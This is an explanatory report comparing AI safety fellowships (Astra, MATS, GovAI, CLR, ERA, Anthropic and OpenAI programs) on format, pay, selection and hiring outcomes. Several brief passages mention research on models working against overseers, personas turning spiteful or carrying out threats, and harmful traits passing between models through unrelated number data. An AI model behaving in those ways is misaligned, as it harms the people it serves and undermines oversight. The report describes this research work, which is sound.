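# Constellation's Astra Fellowship compared with MATS and other AI safety talent programs

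## How the Astra Fellowship works

The Astra Fellowship is a paid, full-time program in Berkeley, California, for people who want to move into AI safety, the field that tries to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Fellows spend about five months on a project, mentored by an experienced researcher or policy specialist. Constellation, a nonprofit research center, runs the program and gives fellows workspace in its building. Several other programs recruit from the same pool, and the best known is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars). The programs' designs reflect different guesses about what newcomers lack: contact with people already in the field, research practice, specialist training in governance or long-term risk, or a place inside an AI company. Critics say these programs are too concentrated in Berkeley and depend too much on one funder.

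### Why the field trains people through fellowships

A mentored fellowship is a paid, fixed-term program in which people who are new to AI safety, or early in their work on it, do a project with a mentor. The mentor sets or approves the project and advises on it, usually once a week. Many programs also employ research managers, who help fellows plan and finish the work.

The format suits employers because they can see months of someone's work before hiring. Kairos and Constellation, which run a training program together, wrote in spring 2026 that research fellowships give newcomers a track record and employers a hiring signal. They argued that people who want to manage or organize have no equivalent and so struggle to get a first job. They counted about 20 research fellowships, which they expected to train between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026. They also thought the field now gains less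 from each extra researcher, at least outside the top tenth, though they were advertising a new program for non-researchers at the time. In *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, a directory for outsiders, Larkin (2026) calls mentored programs the most common route from outside the field into a research role.

### Constellation and Astra's three rounds

Constellation houses more than 25 AI safety and security organizations on seven floors in Berkeley, along with visiting researchers, funders, and people from government and the leading AI companies. It began as a project of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, and is now part of an independent nonprofit, the Constellation Institute. Constellation has received grants from Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. According to Open Philanthropy's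 *Constellation — Coworking Space* (2023), the funder recommended $3 million for the Berkeley office in June 2023, and its other grants to Constellation include $16.75 million for programs and running costs and $3.2 million for general support.

Constellation planned the first Astra round for around 20 people, from January 8 to April 1, 2024, and covered their housing and travel on top of a stipend. The next round began 21 months later. USC Viterbi's *[PhD] Berkeley Constellation Astra Fellowship Opportunity* (2025), whose text comes from Constellation, calls it the second Astra Fellowship, so there was none in between. It ran from January 5 to March 31, 2026, with an optional extension to the end of June, so advertisements from the time give the length as three to six months. The third round is a single five-month block from September 2026 to February 2027, and Constellation mentions no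 extension in its calls for applicants.

Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, the program's main page, lists the five-month format alongside the timetable and extension of the January 2026 round, so these details are easy to confuse. The current terms are in the separate calls for each stream.

Constellation does not appear to have opened a fourth round in autumn 2026. Its Astra page has only a form for registering interest. Larkin's directory listed the same status on November 4, but its wording is so close to Constellation's outdated notice that it adds little independent confirmation. Constellation did take applications that October and November for a different program for founders.

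Astra fellows who live in the UK can work from the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office that Constellation describes as a secondary hub. Constellation expects everyone else to work in Berkeley and considers remote work only in rare cases.

### What fellows do and what they receive

Astra has two streams. Fellows in the empirical stream run experiments on AI models. Their topics include alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend), control (safeguards that should hold even if a model works against its overseers), evaluations of what models can do, and scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check). Fellows in the strategy and governance stream study the risks AI poses, how to respond to them, and how governments and companies could carry out those responses.

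The admission process depends on the stream. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* describes a coding test, work tests and an interview. For the strategy stream, individual mentors screen applicants and may set a work test or ask for writing samples, and an interview follows. Both groups need at least two references. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* encourages applicants to choose a referee from Constellation's own network where possible, which probably favors people who already know someone in it.

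Empirical fellows settle on a project with their mentor, starting from a set of proposals from the host organization. Most strategy fellows work on something close to their mentor's own priorities. Each week, fellows have one meeting with their mentor and another with a research manager from Constellation's staff. The program also includes shared meals, weekly seminars, workshops and tabletop exercises, in which participants act out how a crisis might unfold. Past fellows have produced an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese AI model, and briefed senior officials on AI verification, meaning ways to check that others are keeping to an agreement about AI.

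The stipend is $8,400 a month, or $42,000 over five months. Empirical fellows can also spend up to about $15,000 a month on computing, and strategy fellows get $2,000 for travel to workshops and conferences. Constellation paid for housing in the first round, but the current list of benefits doesn't include it, so fellows who move to Berkeley will probably have to pay their own rent.

Constellation also has staff who work to place fellows in full-time jobs. It expects many fellows to join organizations that supplied mentors, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Michael Chen, for example, worked with the evaluation group METR during the first round and joined its policy team straight afterwards. Fellows who would rather start something of their own can get help with business operations, communications, hiring and fundraising.

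### Who can apply

Constellation writes on the main Astra page that prior "AI safety experience is not required," and Larkin's directory repeats this as a fact about the whole program. The statement is much more accurate for one of the two streams than for the other.

Constellation asks applicants to the empirical stream for strong Python skills and basic knowledge of machine learning and AI safety. A capable software engineer who has done some reading could meet these requirements, although some mentors prefer advanced knowledge.

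For strategy and governance it expects the strongest applicants to have "deep familiarity" with catastrophic risks from AI. In its spring 2026 announcement of the stream, Constellation stated outright that applicants should have prior engagement with AI safety, and it described three kinds of people it wanted:

- Professionals with several years of full-time work in AI safety who want to take on a neglected problem, such as the concentration of power or how to govern a world with very advanced AI.
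- Junior people with less than about a year of full-time work in the field, whose strategic thinking shows in research samples or in what earlier mentors say of them. Constellation gives MATS alumni as an example.
- Mid-career people from policy, national security, law, academia or the AI industry who have already had meaningful exposure to AI safety, for instance through another fellowship.

Constellation considers experienced professionals for an independent route, in which they work on their own question without a mentor but with support from Constellation's staff. It sets a high bar and expects to admit only a few people this way.

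None of the three descriptions fits a beginner. Two of them name graduates of other fellowships, so for many people the strategy stream will be a second program. A lawyer or civil servant who has never worked on AI safety and relies on the main page could easily apply to the wrong stream. The main page's sentence about experience could cover strategy applicants if "experience" means only a paid job in the field, but that reading is a stretch, and a newcomer can realistically enter only the empirical stream.

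### The case for immersion

Constellation's argument for putting fellows in its building starts with a hiring problem. The organizations it hosts say they look for strategic thinking and high agency, and that graduates of established AI safety programs often don't have enough of either for a full-time job. Constellation uses "strategic thinking" to mean reading trends, working out which dangers follow from them, and judging what the field is failing to do about those dangers. "High agency" is the field's term for the habit of taking charge of a vague problem without waiting for instructions.

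A job at a single organization teaches a great deal about the problem that organization works on. Constellation claims that a fellow gets the same depth from working with a mentor's team, and also gets breadth from daily contact with everyone else in the building. The mechanism it proposes is the spread of tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience but seldom write down, and which they pick up from each other mostly by working nearby. A conference is too short for this. *Research Program Coordinator*, a Constellation job advertisement, says that a permanent workspace lets relationships and trust build over time, and predicts that five months there will do more for someone's career and impact than the same work done elsewhere.

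This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Constellation's *Network & Research* credits the building with some papers whose authors would not otherwise have met, and quotes Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, who calls conversations there essential to forming his views on which AI threats matter. Constellation chose these examples, mostly from people for whom things went well, and none of them compares a fellow with someone who did the same project elsewhere. People who eat lunch together every day may also come to share the same assumptions, which would make the range of views narrower than the number of organizations suggests.

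Fellows in London are on the same program but don't work in the Berkeley building. If they did just as well as the Berkeley fellows, the mentoring would look more important than the location. This would be only a rough test, since LISA in London is also a hub and the number of fellows is probably small, but it would be better evidence than testimonials.

Constellation's favorite example of work that began in Astra is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build systems far more capable than people. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean were fellows in Astra's first round, where they first worked with Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author. During the program, the three began a scenario that eventually became *AI 2027*. They later founded the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published it. Lifland and Dean call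 Astra "a really important program for us" and are now listed as Astra mentors.

The fellowship brought three people together, and the work they started continued after it ended, which is the sort of result Constellation says immersion is for. It is less clear how much of the result is due to Astra, because much of it was already in place. Kokotajlo had written a forerunner in August 2021, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents the new scenario as its promised sequel. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began. The fellows also had relevant experience. According to the short biographies by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues in *AI 2027*, Lifland ranked first on a forecasting leaderboard run by the research institute RAND and had already helped found an organization. Dean was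 a leader of Harvard's AI safety student group. Other contributors to the finished scenario included Thomas Larsen, who had run an AI policy advocacy group, and Astral Codex Ten's author, who joined as a part-time volunteer.

Kokotajlo might have found Lifland anyway, since the world of AI forecasting is small, or the sequel might have come out a year later or been worse. It's impossible to know from this example, or to separate the effect of the building from the effect of having Kokotajlo as a mentor. The example is also a poor guide to what an applicant can expect, because it concerns two fellows out of about twenty, and Constellation picked them as an example once it knew how their project had turned out. Fellows more usually end up with a job in the field, and Constellation reports that over 80% of the first round now work full-time in AI safety. Aryan Bhatt is a typical successful case.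 He worked under Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, later joined Redwood, and now runs a team there.

### Constellation's other programs

Astra is one of four programs that Constellation runs for people at different stages.

| Program | Intended for | Length | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra Fellowship | People moving into AI safety; in strategy, also some with experience | 5 months | Stipend, research manager, usually a mentor |
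| Visiting Fellowship | People already working full-time in AI safety | 3–6 months | Housing, travel and meals, but no stipend |
| Founders Residency, successor to the Incubator | Founders who have settled on what to build | 6 months | Desks, advice and introductions to funders, but no direct funding |
| Generator Residency | Generalists, such as program managers, organizers and recruiters | 3 months | Stipend, housing, project budget and mentorship |

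Constellation's Visiting Fellowship has no compulsory activities. Visitors bring their own work and come to be around the other people there. Constellation set it up largely for people who live outside the Bay Area. The Generator Residency, which Constellation runs with Kairos, had its first 27 residents in summer 2026.

Constellation's *Programs* still describes the Incubator as offering four months of funding, but in Kairos and Constellation's *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, a resident who had been helping with the Incubator mentioned that a more ambitious relaunch was coming. The Founders Residency, whose first cohort starts on January 11, 2027, fits that description. Constellation directs people to Astra instead if they are still deciding what to build. The same resident noted that Astra had begun accepting some founders and people who were only curious about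 founding, so the division between the two programs is not strict.

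## How Astra and MATS differ

When Constellation announced Astra in autumn 2023, a reader asked in the comments why anyone would choose it over MATS, which was running that same winter. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, replied that MATS would have 50 to 60 fellows, compared with about 20 at Astra. He compared MATS to an accelerated PhD, meant to turn people into research leads. It offered a four-month extension, coaching from its own staff, and a network of alumni who had started organizations such as Apollo Research. It had also run several cohorts already, while Astra had run none.

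Kidd said Astra was the "obviously better choice" in some areas. MATS had no governance mentors that winter, while Astra had Daniel Kokotajlo, Richard Ngo, and staff from Open Philanthropy and ARC Evals (now METR). People interested in AI ethics, or in big-picture forecasting of the kind Open Philanthropy's researchers did, also had more to gain from Astra. The two programs overlapped in technical research, and four well-known researchers, including Buck Shlegeris and Owain Evans, were mentoring in both. Constellation replied that it thought the main differences were the mentors and the building.

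### How far they have converged

MATS began in late 2021 with five participants. Kidd was one of them, and told *Into AI Safety* podcast host Haimes that the pilot was a part-time online reading group followed by two-month research projects. By summer 2026 the program had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. That autumn it moved from two cohorts a year to three.

MATS no longer trails Astra in governance. It now has seven tracks: empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, founding and field-building, and biosecurity. It added the last two in autumn 2026. In 2023, Kidd sent governance applicants to Astra partly because of Kokotajlo, but Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project now supplies mentors to both programs.

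The balance of subjects still differs. Constellation's main Astra page lists 34 mentors for strategy and governance and 11 for empirical research. At MATS, 107 of the 126 people who got offers for summer 2026 had chosen the empirical track, and 17 had chosen policy and strategy. Applicants could choose several tracks, so these numbers overlap. Someone who wants many colleagues working on strategy will probably find more of them at Astra.

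| | Astra, September 2026 round | MATS, 2026 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 months | 12 weeks in summer, 10 in autumn |
| Cohort size | No figure in the calls for applicants; about 20 planned for the 2024 round | 120 in summer |
| Seniority | Newcomers with coding skills (empirical); people who already know the field (strategy) | All levels, with a separate residency for experienced researchers |
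| Mentoring | Weekly meeting | At least an hour a week |
| Research management | Weekly meeting | Weekly meeting for most fellows |
| Location | Berkeley, or London for people in the UK | Mostly Berkeley, also London, with a few streams in Washington |
| Subjects | Empirical research; strategy and governance | Both of these, plus theory, security, founding and biosecurity |
| Stipend | $8,400 a month | $15,000 in total in summer; $5,000 a month in autumn |
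| Housing and travel | Not among the listed benefits, apart from $2,000 for conference travel in strategy | Covered, along with meals |
| Computing | Up to $15,000 a month (empirical) | $12,000 in total in summer; $8,000 a month in autumn |
| Extension | None announced | 6 to 12 months |

MATS streams are much narrower than Astra streams. Each is usually one mentor or team with its own research agenda, and MATS's *Autumn 2026* compares applying to streams with applying to PhD supervisors. Some streams give fellows more freedom than others. One biosecurity mentor lets fellows choose almost any project in the area, while the mentors of a cybersecurity stream set the direction. Anthropic's mentors share a single large stream. They pitch projects at the start, and fellows try them out for about a week before stating their preferences. Astra's empirical stream works similarly.

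MATS has looser seniority requirements than Astra's strategy stream. None of its tracks requires AI safety experience, and it encourages policy professionals to apply if they write well, know how government works and can handle the technical side. So a civil servant who has never worked on AI safety has a realistic chance at MATS. In August 2026, MATS also opened a residency for researchers who already have a substantial body of work. It lasts 6 to 24 months and takes up to 30 people a year.

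### What the money comes to

Astra pays $42,000 over five months. MATS paid $5,000 a month for ten weeks in autumn 2026, which comes to about $11,500 in calendar months. The total may be closer to $12,500, because MATS seems to count four weeks as a month. It advertised $15,000 for the 12 weeks of summer, which is three months at the same rate.

MATS fellows also get housing, meals and travel. Astra's stipend was $3,400 a month higher in autumn 2026, but a fellow who has to rent in Berkeley could easily spend most of that difference on housing and food. MATS has raised its stipend to $6,400 a month for the round starting in January 2027. That cuts the difference to $2,000, so some people will now be better off each month at MATS.

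The larger complication is that most MATS fellows continue into an extension, so comparing ten weeks at MATS with five months at Astra is misleading for them. In a guide for applicants, MATS (2026) puts the share who continue at about 75% and estimates that the extension accounts for 60% of all the time people spend in the program. Fellows have to earn the extension through their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of work they submit during the main phase, whereas Astra guarantees its five months from the start. For the January round, the extension pays $7,680 a month, or $46,080 for the minimum six months. A fellow who does the 12-week main phase and the shortest extension would receive about $65,000 over about nine months.

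Computing budgets have converged too. An empirical fellow at Astra can spend up to $75,000 over the whole program, far more than the $12,000 MATS offered in summer 2026. From January, technical fellows at MATS can spend up to $16,000 a month, slightly above Astra's rate.

### How MATS chooses its fellows

The most detailed account of selection at MATS is *MATS fellow selection* (May 10, 2026), a collection of 31 short analyses. It has no named author or publisher and sits on a separate site from MATS's own. But it almost certainly comes from MATS staff or someone working for them, because it uses application records and mentor ratings that only MATS would hold and recommends changes for the program's next round. Its count of offers also fits the cohort size that MATS announced. The figures are reasonable to rely on, though MATS hasn't formally put its name to them.

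Before summer 2026 each stream reviewed its own applicants. That summer MATS reviewed everyone centrally first, in three stages. *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers:

1. **Automated screen.** Applicants described their background and motivation and picked tracks. A language model removed those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. Of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed.
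2. **Scored rubric.** Language models graded the remaining applications, and 804 people advanced. The overview of the analysis says about 600, but that seems to describe the cutoff by score, and MATS let others through by separate routes.
3. **Mentor ranking.** Applicants chose streams. Mentors followed up with 519 of them, usually through a work test or interview, and ranked 189. MATS made 126 offers, or 5.7% of everyone who applied, and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

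For the empirical track, the rubric score was 50% research skills, 35% technical execution and 15% soft skills. Half of the technical part was machine learning engineering, and the rest was software engineering and mathematics. MATS then multiplied the research skills score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant. An applicant who scored 8 out of 10 on everything would end up with 8.0 if their experience was directly relevant, but 6.4 if it was distant.

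Among empirical applicants, a randomly chosen person whom mentors later ranked had a higher rubric score than a randomly chosen person whom they didn't 82% of the time, where chance would give 50%. That overstates the rubric's accuracy, because mentors mostly saw only the people it let through. Among applicants who reached the final stage, the figure was 68%. *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* also found that mentors working on control and oversight favored software engineering and soft skills, while those in interpretability, who study what happens inside a model, favored mathematics and research experience.

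Kidd calls the overall design a "chain of trust", in which MATS picks a committee of experts, the committee helps pick mentors, and the mentors pick fellows. Kidd also told Haimes that MATS looks for the people it can turn into research leads fastest, which isn't the same as the people it would help most.

MATS changed its application process slightly for the January 2027 round. It added a 20-minute reasoning test, and the final match considered applicants' rankings of streams as well as mentors' rankings of applicants. Applications for summer 2027 open on December 17, 2026.

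### One applicant's experience of both

yeedrag, a pseudonymous blogger, applied to both programs, probably for their rounds in early 2026, and got into Astra but not MATS. This is one person's experience, and it predates the changes above.

yeedrag spent 22 hours on the MATS application, including 13 on questions set by individual streams, and got full marks on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test. A mentor yeedrag hadn't applied to then asked for a research proposal as a work test, but yeedrag didn't get an offer.

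yeedrag's Astra application took 17.5 hours, including the coding test, which yeedrag didn't have to retake because Astra and MATS let applicants reuse their scores and references. Astra then set a five-hour research exercise in which applicants had to form hypotheses on an assigned topic, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation. Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute each sent essay-style work tests. The only interview, with Google DeepMind, lasted half an hour. yeedrag ran out of time on the coding problem, talked through a solution instead, and was unprepared for a question about a half-forgotten research idea from the application, but still received an offer to work with Scott Emmons.

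Astra isn't necessarily easier to get into than MATS. At least one applicant for autumn 2026 was accepted by MATS and rejected by Astra. Admission to both programs depends on whether a particular mentor wants the applicant, so a rejection from one is weak evidence about someone's chances at the other. But because the programs share references and coding test results, a weak reference or a poor test result could hurt an applicant's chances at both.

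### What should selection reward?

In November 2025 Kidd argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field should grow much faster, and added in the comments that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, was astonished, and thought it obvious that the typical MATS fellow had been getting worse. Habryka claimed that by the end of the program, half of the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Recent fellows might be better at machine learning than earlier ones, but Habryka thought they would contribute less to the field.

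Kidd replied that the acceptance rate had dropped from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all gone up. Kidd rejected the claim about half the fellows but agreed that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy, which Kidd considered good.

A low acceptance rate can't settle the argument. The rate falls whenever applications grow faster than places, even if the strongest applicants are no different. If another 2,000 people with no chance of admission had applied in summer 2026, the rate would have roughly halved with the same fellows admitted. Being very selective also improves only the qualities a program selects for. Habryka's theory was that MATS increasingly attracts people who want a prestigious, well-paid machine learning career and learn to look good on its tests. If he was right,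 the acceptance rate would also fall. The rate has since gone back up, to 5.7% in summer 2026, when MATS ran its largest cohort, but that isn't proof of decline either.

Mentor ratings are better evidence, but they don't clearly support Kidd. The selection analysis found that they stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth cohort to the ninth (roughly summer 2024 to early 2026), though they may have risen before that. Mentors rate fellows on research, AI safety knowledge and commitment to the mission, but the scores mostly move together, which suggests they reflect a general impression. The mentors have also changed. Habryka guessed that ratings had improved because more mentors now wanted only machine learning skill, and Kidd said this was basically right. Many mentors care mainly about whether a fellow can carry out research and think strategic judgment can be learned later on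 the job, which Kidd saw as a good thing.

Coding scores are the weakest part of Kidd's case. *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that in three cohorts, coding scores predicted who got into MATS but had almost no relationship with how mentors later rated the fellows' work. This is partly to be expected, because most people who got in had good scores, which left little variation to measure. In two of the cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores also got somewhat lower ratings for AI safety knowledge, with correlations of -0.18 and -0.33, but there was no such link in the third. The negative correlations could arise simply because MATS admits some people for their coding and others for their understanding. They don't show that fellows have changed over the years, but they do mean that a high coding score isn't evidence that someone understands AI safety.

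Lermen, a fellow in the fourth and eighth cohorts, compared the two in *Simon Lermen's Shortform*. In the eighth, Lermen met some people who had apparently never thought much about existential risk, but found that most were very concerned about it. Lermen guessed that quality had slipped slightly, and said the earlier cohort had more really impressive people but also more very incompetent ones. If most of a program's value comes from a few exceptional people, as one reply suggested, average quality could rise while the program got worse.

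The underlying disagreement is about what the field lacks. One person who replied to Lermen argued that senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out, so the field needs skilled people to run the experiments, and someone can build useful research tools without worrying about extinction. The other side answered that fellows can take any job afterwards, and those who don't care about the problem could use their training to make AI more powerful. Better test scores probably wouldn't resolve this, because both sides could be right about different jobs.

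Employers told Constellation that fellowship graduates lack strategic thinking, a milder version of Habryka's complaint, and Astra's strategy stream is Constellation's response. Constellation selects fellows for this skill, has them practice explaining how their work would reduce risk, and has them test their plans against the incentives of policymakers and AI companies. The first fellows in the redesigned stream started in September 2026, so there are no results yet. Habryka's criticism could apply equally to Astra's empirical stream, where Constellation requires only basic knowledge of AI safety.

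## Fellowships at GovAI, CLR, ERA and the AI companies

Someone who already knows what they want to work on may not need a general program in Berkeley. GovAI, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and ERA run shorter fellowships in England, and GovAI also runs one in Washington. Anthropic and OpenAI run fellowships in which their own researchers mentor the fellows.

### GovAI

GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is a nonprofit that studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. It runs three-month fellowships for people starting their careers and for established professionals who are new to AI governance, such as economists, cybersecurity specialists and China scholars. The fellowships have no formal requirements, but GovAI expects the most promising applicants to have relevant graduate study or work experience.

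Fellows on the research track of GovAI's London fellowship choose their own topic. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, they spend two weeks exploring the field and then settle on a proposal with their mentor, whom GovAI calls a supervisor. Research managers help them decide what to produce, anything from a journal article to an op-ed. Most strategy fellows at Astra stay close to their mentor's priorities, so GovAI is probably the better choice for someone who arrives with a question of their own. But the two weeks of exploration leave only about ten weeks for the research itself, which isn't long for a serious piece of policy work.

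The applied track is for people who don't want to be researchers. GovAI or a partner organization pitches a project, and the fellow carries it out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the research nonprofit FAR.AI pitched projects for summer 2026. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lists past projects that include a series of events, an outreach and brand strategy for an AI safety organization, and memos to inform policy still being developed. This track partly fills the gap that Kairos and Constellation saw for people who want to manage or organize.

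London fellows receive £12,000 for 12 weeks, along with travel support and weekday lunches, and GovAI can sponsor their visas. The Washington program pays $21,000 for 12 weeks but admits only people who already have the right to work in the US. Fellows there choose their own topics, with an emphasis on US policy and on working with both parties. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* may allow part-time participation by government staffers and think tank researchers who already work in the city. Many of them couldn't leave their jobs for five months in Berkeley, and the people they most need to know are in Washington.

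GovAI had a record 74 fellows in 2025, the first year it hosted cohorts in both London and Washington, DC. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) reports 36 fellows in the London cohort of January to April 2026, and its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) reports 16 in the DC cohort of June to August.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk

CLR is a London research organization that works on s-risks, the risks of future suffering on an extreme scale. Much AI safety work aims to stop people from losing control of AI or being killed by it. CLR's researchers study what could make the outcome even worse, and their conclusions determine what fellows work on.

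An AI system could come to want suffering, so CLR's main research agenda is about the personas that language models adopt and the conditions under which those personas become spiteful, sadistic or eager to punish. AI systems could also get into conflicts with each other and carry out terrible threats. CLR therefore studies safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how AI systems bargain that make conflict less harmful without weakening anyone's bargaining position. For example, developers might build an AI system to take threats against something unimportant as seriously as threats against people. A blackmailer could then threaten the unimportant thing with just as much leverage, but would do little damage by carrying out the threat.

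The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has run a summer fellowship every year from 2020 to 2026, according to the program's page, *Summer Research Fellowship*. CLR's *Summer Research Fellowship 2026* describes the latest round, which lasted eight weeks from June 29, preferably in London. Fellows received £4,925 a month, or about £9,000 in total, plus travel and immigration costs if they moved there. Each fellow had a mentor and worked as part of CLR's team. In the empirical stream, fellows could propose a project, take one of CLR's suggested questions or join a CLR researcher's existing project.

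CLR mainly wanted people who were seriously considering a move into s-risk research, and said the bar would probably be higher for others. Seniority mattered less, and past fellows have included high school students and people with PhDs. For the empirical stream, CLR looked for research experience, preferably with language models, and counted work from earlier fellowships such as MATS. It also encouraged applications from people who knew little about s-risks but were interested in its experiments. It expected to take at most one fellow for s-risk macrostrategy, the study of which interventions would reduce these risks and how they might backfire. Much of the fellowship therefore now resembles other technical AI safety work, except that concern about s-risks guides the choice of questions.

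CLR puts learning ahead of finished research. Some past fellows didn't start their main project until more than a month in, over halfway through the program. Some of the work has still been influential. Daniel Tan used the fellowship to develop ideas that led to inoculation prompting, a technique in which developers ask a model for a bad trait during training so that it is less likely to show that trait afterwards. Tan then joined CLR as a researcher.

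Most of the researchers the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has hired over the last four years were former CLR fellows. The share of fellows who get jobs there could still be low, because a small organization can fill nearly all its vacancies from its fellowship without hiring most of the fellows. CLR doesn't publish the number of fellows alongside its hiring claim.

Applying to these fellowships takes less time than applying to the larger programs. The first form can take five minutes, the written questions one to three hours, and the research test about eight hours. CLR paid £350 for the test. One applicant, yeedrag, spent 22 hours on the MATS application.

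### ERA

ERA, the Existential Risk Alliance, runs a ten-week fellowship in Cambridge, England. It covers both technical and governance work, which makes it the most general of the English programs. Plan Canada's *ERA:AI Fellowship Summer 2026*, which reposts ERA's call for applicants, describes full funding, expert mentors and research support for researchers and entrepreneurs. The 2026 round ran from July 6 to September 11, and ERA planned a separate fellowship on AI and biosecurity for the same weeks.

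ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists 24 people: seven in technical safety, eight in technical governance and nine in governance. Technical governance covers engineering questions that affect whether rules about AI can work. Joshua Obayomi, for instance, studied whether reinforcement learning makes it cheaper to train a model on computers spread over many sites. If it does, inspectors who watch only the largest data centers could miss more training. Governance topics included the criminal liability of companies that develop dangerous AI and how UK public services should report AI incidents. With topics this varied, fellows probably have a lot of say in what they study.

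The cohort was just as mixed in seniority. Obayomi was one of several undergraduates. Yolanda Jinxin Ma had more than 15 years of experience, including nearly a decade at the UN Development Programme, and Miguel Guerrero had advised the office of Spain's prime minister on AI.

People don't all do these programs in the same order. Jazon Szabo already had a PhD in alignment and had completed MATS and LASR, another technical AI safety fellowship, before joining ERA's ten-week summer program. Szabo's ERA project was about legitimacy in AI alignment and the threat of authoritarianism, so one reason to do another fellowship may be to try a different kind of question. CLR also recruits people who have already completed a larger program, and it accepts MATS projects as research experience.

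### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic started its Fellows Program in December 2024. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, it was initially for 10 to 15 people and lasted six months. It now lasts four months, and Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship as a pilot, with the first round running from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). Other AI companies have related programs, though Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) notes that Google's aren't always explicitly about alignment.

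Anthropic's mentors pitch projects that fit the company's research priorities. Fellows choose a project and shape the details with their mentor. OpenAI published a list of priority areas, including safety evaluation, privacy and the oversight of AI agents, but didn't say in its announcement whether fellows or mentors propose the projects. It described the program as support for independent research and invited social scientists as well as engineers. Anthropic wants people with strong technical skills who can program in Python, but requires no PhD, publications or earlier machine learning experience. Both companies say they care more about research ability than credentials.

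Fellows at the AI companies get limited inside access. OpenAI gives them credits for its API, the interface through which outside developers use its models, but no access to internal systems. Anthropic said in its launch announcement, *Introducing the Anthropic Fellows Program*, that all projects would use public APIs and open-source models. In a call for applicants that closed in January 2026, it wrote that fellows would "primarily" use such tools, which leaves room for exceptions. Anthropic's fellows mostly work remotely or from shared offices in Berkeley or London, where mentors visit them. Their computing budget is about $15,000 a month, the same as for Astra's empirical fellows.

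The pay is much higher than elsewhere. In that same call, Anthropic offered $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month, which is twice Astra's stipend. Fellows in London were to get £2,310 a week, compared with £1,000 at GovAI. But Anthropic didn't sponsor visas, so applicants needed the right to work in the US, the UK or Canada. OpenAI also pays a monthly stipend, but didn't give the amount in its announcement.

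Both companies expect fellows to publish something. OpenAI asks for a substantial output such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Anthropic originally wanted every fellow to be first or joint first author of a paper, and now aims more loosely for a public output. In one of the better-known results, fellows had a model that "loved owls" generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on them. The second model picked up the preference for owls, even though the numbers had nothing to do with them. The effect occurred only when both models came from the same base model, and it also occurred with harmful traits.

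### How many fellows does Anthropic hire?

Over 80% of the Anthropic program's first cohort produced papers. In the call for applications that closed in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer. One claim about the program misreports this as over 40% of the first cohort joining the company, but some fellows may have declined their offers.

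By autumn 2026, Anthropic had replaced both figures, reporting that over 65% of fellows had published work from the fellowship and that over 35% of those in past cohorts had joined Anthropic to work full-time on safety. The new figures don't necessarily mean that results got worse, because joining is a stricter measure than receiving an offer, and publishing may be stricter than producing a paper. Recent fellows have also had less time to publish.

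Even the lower hiring figure is high. Hiring 35% of 200 people would have given Anthropic 70 new safety staff from one program in less than two years, though the true number may be smaller because the percentage covers only past cohorts. Anthropic doesn't guarantee fellows a job, but it asks for applicants who would be interested in one. OpenAI doesn't mention jobs in its announcement, and its first fellows haven't finished yet.

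### The overlap with Astra

Constellation handles applications and interviews for Anthropic's fellowship and runs the Berkeley workspace where many of Anthropic's fellows work. OpenAI's fellows can also work at Constellation, and applicants to OpenAI's program use a Constellation contact address.

The programs also share mentors. The Astra page marks three of its 11 empirical mentors, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, as taking part through their companies' fellowships. Anyone who wants to work with one of them should check which program they would be joining, since the pay and terms could be quite different. But a company fellow in Berkeley can get much of what Constellation offers Astra fellows, including the building and the people in it. An empirical researcher choosing between Astra and Anthropic's fellowship is mostly choosing whose projects to work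 on, how much to be paid, and which employer will see their work most closely.

### What specialist and company programs cost

A specialist program makes the most sense when the relevant experts and employers aren't in Berkeley. A lawyer who wants to work on US legislation will probably gain more from three months of meeting people in Washington than from daily lunches with interpretability researchers. At CLR, a fellow can discuss s-risks with a whole team that works on them, while most general programs would have one or two such mentors at most. But a general program can sometimes serve an unusual interest. Astra, for example, has Caspar Oesterheld, who helped develop the idea of safe Pareto improvements.

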